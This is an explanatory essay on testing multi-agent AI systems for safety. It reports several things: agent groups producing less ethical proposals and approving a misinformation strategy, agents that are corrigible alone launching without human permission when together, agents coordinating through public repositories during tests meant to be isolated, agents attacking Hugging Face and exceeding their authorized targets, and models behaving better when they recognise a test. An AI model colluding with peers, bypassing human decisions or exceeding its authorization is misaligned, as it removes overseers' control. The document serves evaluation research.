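Some groups misbehave even though no member sets a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with groups whose members had different roles and a common goal. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents wrote a proposal for a business client. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. For example, one client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, a task based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had raised its own profits through discriminatory lending.

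In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software for a news recommender, which could gain views by promoting misinformation, and for a hospital treatment policy, which could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

Groups running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that met the business goals better than those from single agents but scored lower on ethics, which the researchers judged by the principles in Claude's constitution. The total gap in ethics scores was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also scored the groups lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

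Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. A manager agent split the job into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole. Agents that did object had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

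A comparison of two Claude versions shows what a solo test would have missed. The table gives differences in ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Group's shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Group's shortfall, Opus 4.5 | Single agent's gain from the newer model | Group's gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
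| Sepsis policy | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

On the business proposals, the two versions scored almost the same when agents were tested alone, although the groups improved by half the scale. The solo scores ranked the versions correctly, but in two of the three settings they missed most of the group improvement. Better training can therefore fix a group problem, as it did twice here, without the solo test showing it.

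All the agents in each of these groups ran on one model, so the results don't directly show how mixed groups behave. The gap also did not appear with every model. GPT-4.1 agents scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and groups running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format.

Testing one model alone can also give misleading results about whether it accepts human control. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible together.

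In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign at once, wait for a human manager to decide, or scrap it. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, so the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. The first agent's expected profits are:

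| The other agent | Launch | Wait | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps its campaign | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Waits | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Launches | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.48 |

The first agent waits if the other campaign is certain not to run, so it would pass a test run on it alone. In the other two rows, it does better by launching. If it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way about the first agent's campaign, so both launch without permission.

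Agrawal and colleagues give the exact condition for waiting when beliefs follow a bell curve:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Here μ is the average change in profit that the agent expects from launching, σ² is the variance of that change, and β, which is 1 in this example, measures how error-prone the manager is. With no other campaign, μ is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so the agent waits. If the other campaign is running, a launch only moves 40% of the budget from one campaign to the other. The expected change falls to 0.4 × 0.96, or 0.384, but its variance is 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. Because the expected change is now above the limit, the agent is too sure of the effect of launching to leave the decision to an error-prone manager.

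If the two profits added up, agents that wait when alone would also wait together. Even a small bonus for running both campaigns can change this. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign waits when alone, but it launches if the bonus is 0.15, because the total of 0.55 is over the limit.

This is a theory of two agents that move at the same time and can't communicate, so it doesn't show how often language models would behave this way. It does suggest that a shutdown test should measure how close an agent comes to acting as well as whether it waits, since the first agent waited by a margin of 0.01.

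### The number of possible mixtures

Running real mixtures would reveal feedback and failures that nobody thought to plant, but no tester could run them all. Ten agents drawn from four models can form 13! / (10! × 3!) = 286 different populations, of which 282 are mixed. That count treats the agents as interchangeable. If they have ten different roles, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign models to the roles.

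Emergence World tested one of these mixtures, with three agents from each of two models and two agents from each of two others. There are 25,200 ways to assign that mix of models to the town's ten roles, not counting changes to who could talk to whom.

The number also grows quickly with each release. A fifth model raises it from 286 to 1,001. The number of planted-peer tests grows much more slowly. If each of four models supplies the bad examples for every model, including itself, there are 16 combinations, and a fifth model raises this to 25.

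A tester could learn a lot from a small selection of populations. With four models, there are 4 uniform populations, 12 with nine agents on one model and one on another, and 6 split evenly between two models. Testing these 22 populations would show whether a single newcomer can change a group and whether two models behave worse together than separately, but it would miss effects that need three or more models.

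The layout of the group may matter less, at least for some tasks. Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and roles of 90 consultancies and found that the gap between groups and single agents didn't depend strongly on any of these factors. But all the agents in each consultancy ran on the same model, and layout may still determine how far cheating spreads, even if it makes little difference to a business proposal.

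### What developers and governments test now

Developers publish most of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that current evaluations do not measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. According to Anderson, Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

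In September, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 continued the emphasis on capability by placing its "Multi-Agent" section among the capability tests. The company's automated behavior audit consists of about 4,100 investigations for each model and scores one target model at a time.

Some of the audit's measures resemble planted-peer tests. In one, a message supposedly from another AI asks the model to help undermine a safety measure or copy its own weights to an unauthorized server. This tests whether the model goes along with a peer's request, which is different from following a peer's example.

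In a separate test relevant to whether one model can safely monitor another, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behavior after being told that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. It was more lenient toward Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit needs more scenarios with impossible tasks, like those that led OpenAI's agents to seek each other out before they attacked Hugging Face.

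OpenAI has based a test on that attack. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the company's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in how the models respond to the pressure that started the incident. But OpenAI describes testing a single model, and the biggest jump in participation came after agents on the message board learned that a peer's method worked. Testing that step would require showing Astra the board as well as the impossible task.

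OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The company now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which could catch some of what its tests miss. Both companies' cards date from September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.

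A safety test meant for a single model can become a group test without the tester's knowledge, and its results then no longer give a true baseline. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute was running cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 when it found that instances in separate runs were using public code repositories to coordinate with other agents. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. OpenAI's agents also found each other, though OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation.

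Official guidance identifies the problem but doesn't yet settle how to test for it. The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what organizations can control when their agents encounter other agents. The report lists multi-agent evaluation as one of the gaps in the methods that safeguards depend on, and makes no policy recommendations.

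The framework's three tiers also determine what an organization can test. If it runs every agent itself, it knows the mixture of models and can test it in advance. If several organizations share a platform under agreed rules, they could test their agents together. On the open internet, nobody knows which models an agent will meet, so organizations have to rely mostly on planted-peer tests and monitoring after release.

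### A test design that fits the evidence

The evidence favors testing in stages, with cheap tests of single models used to choose a few expensive tests of groups:

1. Run each model alone, with the instructions it will have in use, and check that it really is isolated.
2. Show it peers' behavior, using cheats that real agents on several companies' models wrote. Vary the number of cheats, whether the system accepted them, and whether anyone objected.
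3. Use the resulting rates to predict how far each behavior would spread in different mixtures.
4. Run a small set of live groups, including uniform ones, some with a planted cheat and some without.
5. Give some groups a divided task with an ethical conflict, and give others an order to stop.

The live groups should include some mixtures that look safe and some whose predicted reproduction number is near 1, where a small error can change whether a behavior is predicted to fade or spread. If the groups behave as predicted, a tester has reason to trust the predictions for untested mixtures. If they don't, the difference gives an estimate of what feedback and group habits add. Each mixture needs several runs, with the models rotated through the roles, because the effect of one unusual agent or role can otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the mixture. The last stage matters because the earlier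 ones could pass a group that fails in the ways that Shen and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues describe.

Rare misconduct is hard to measure with this design. An agent that starts cheating on its own 1% of the time looks safe in a solo test, but in a group of 256 independent agents, there is a 92% chance that at least one will cheat. To keep that chance below 10%, the rate would have to be about 0.04% or lower, and a tester would need roughly 7,300 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. For behaviors that spread easily, a solo test may therefore need far more than the 78 or 84 agents that Vaid used for most conditions.

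Models may also recognize a planted record as a test and behave better than they would in real use. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its Astra results. Access is also an obstacle, because a developer would need to run competitors' models at scale, and those models' safety filters may block some of the tasks, as Hu and colleagues found with GPT-5.5. A new version of any model in the mixture could also make the results out of date, as the change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 did for two of the three kinds of task.
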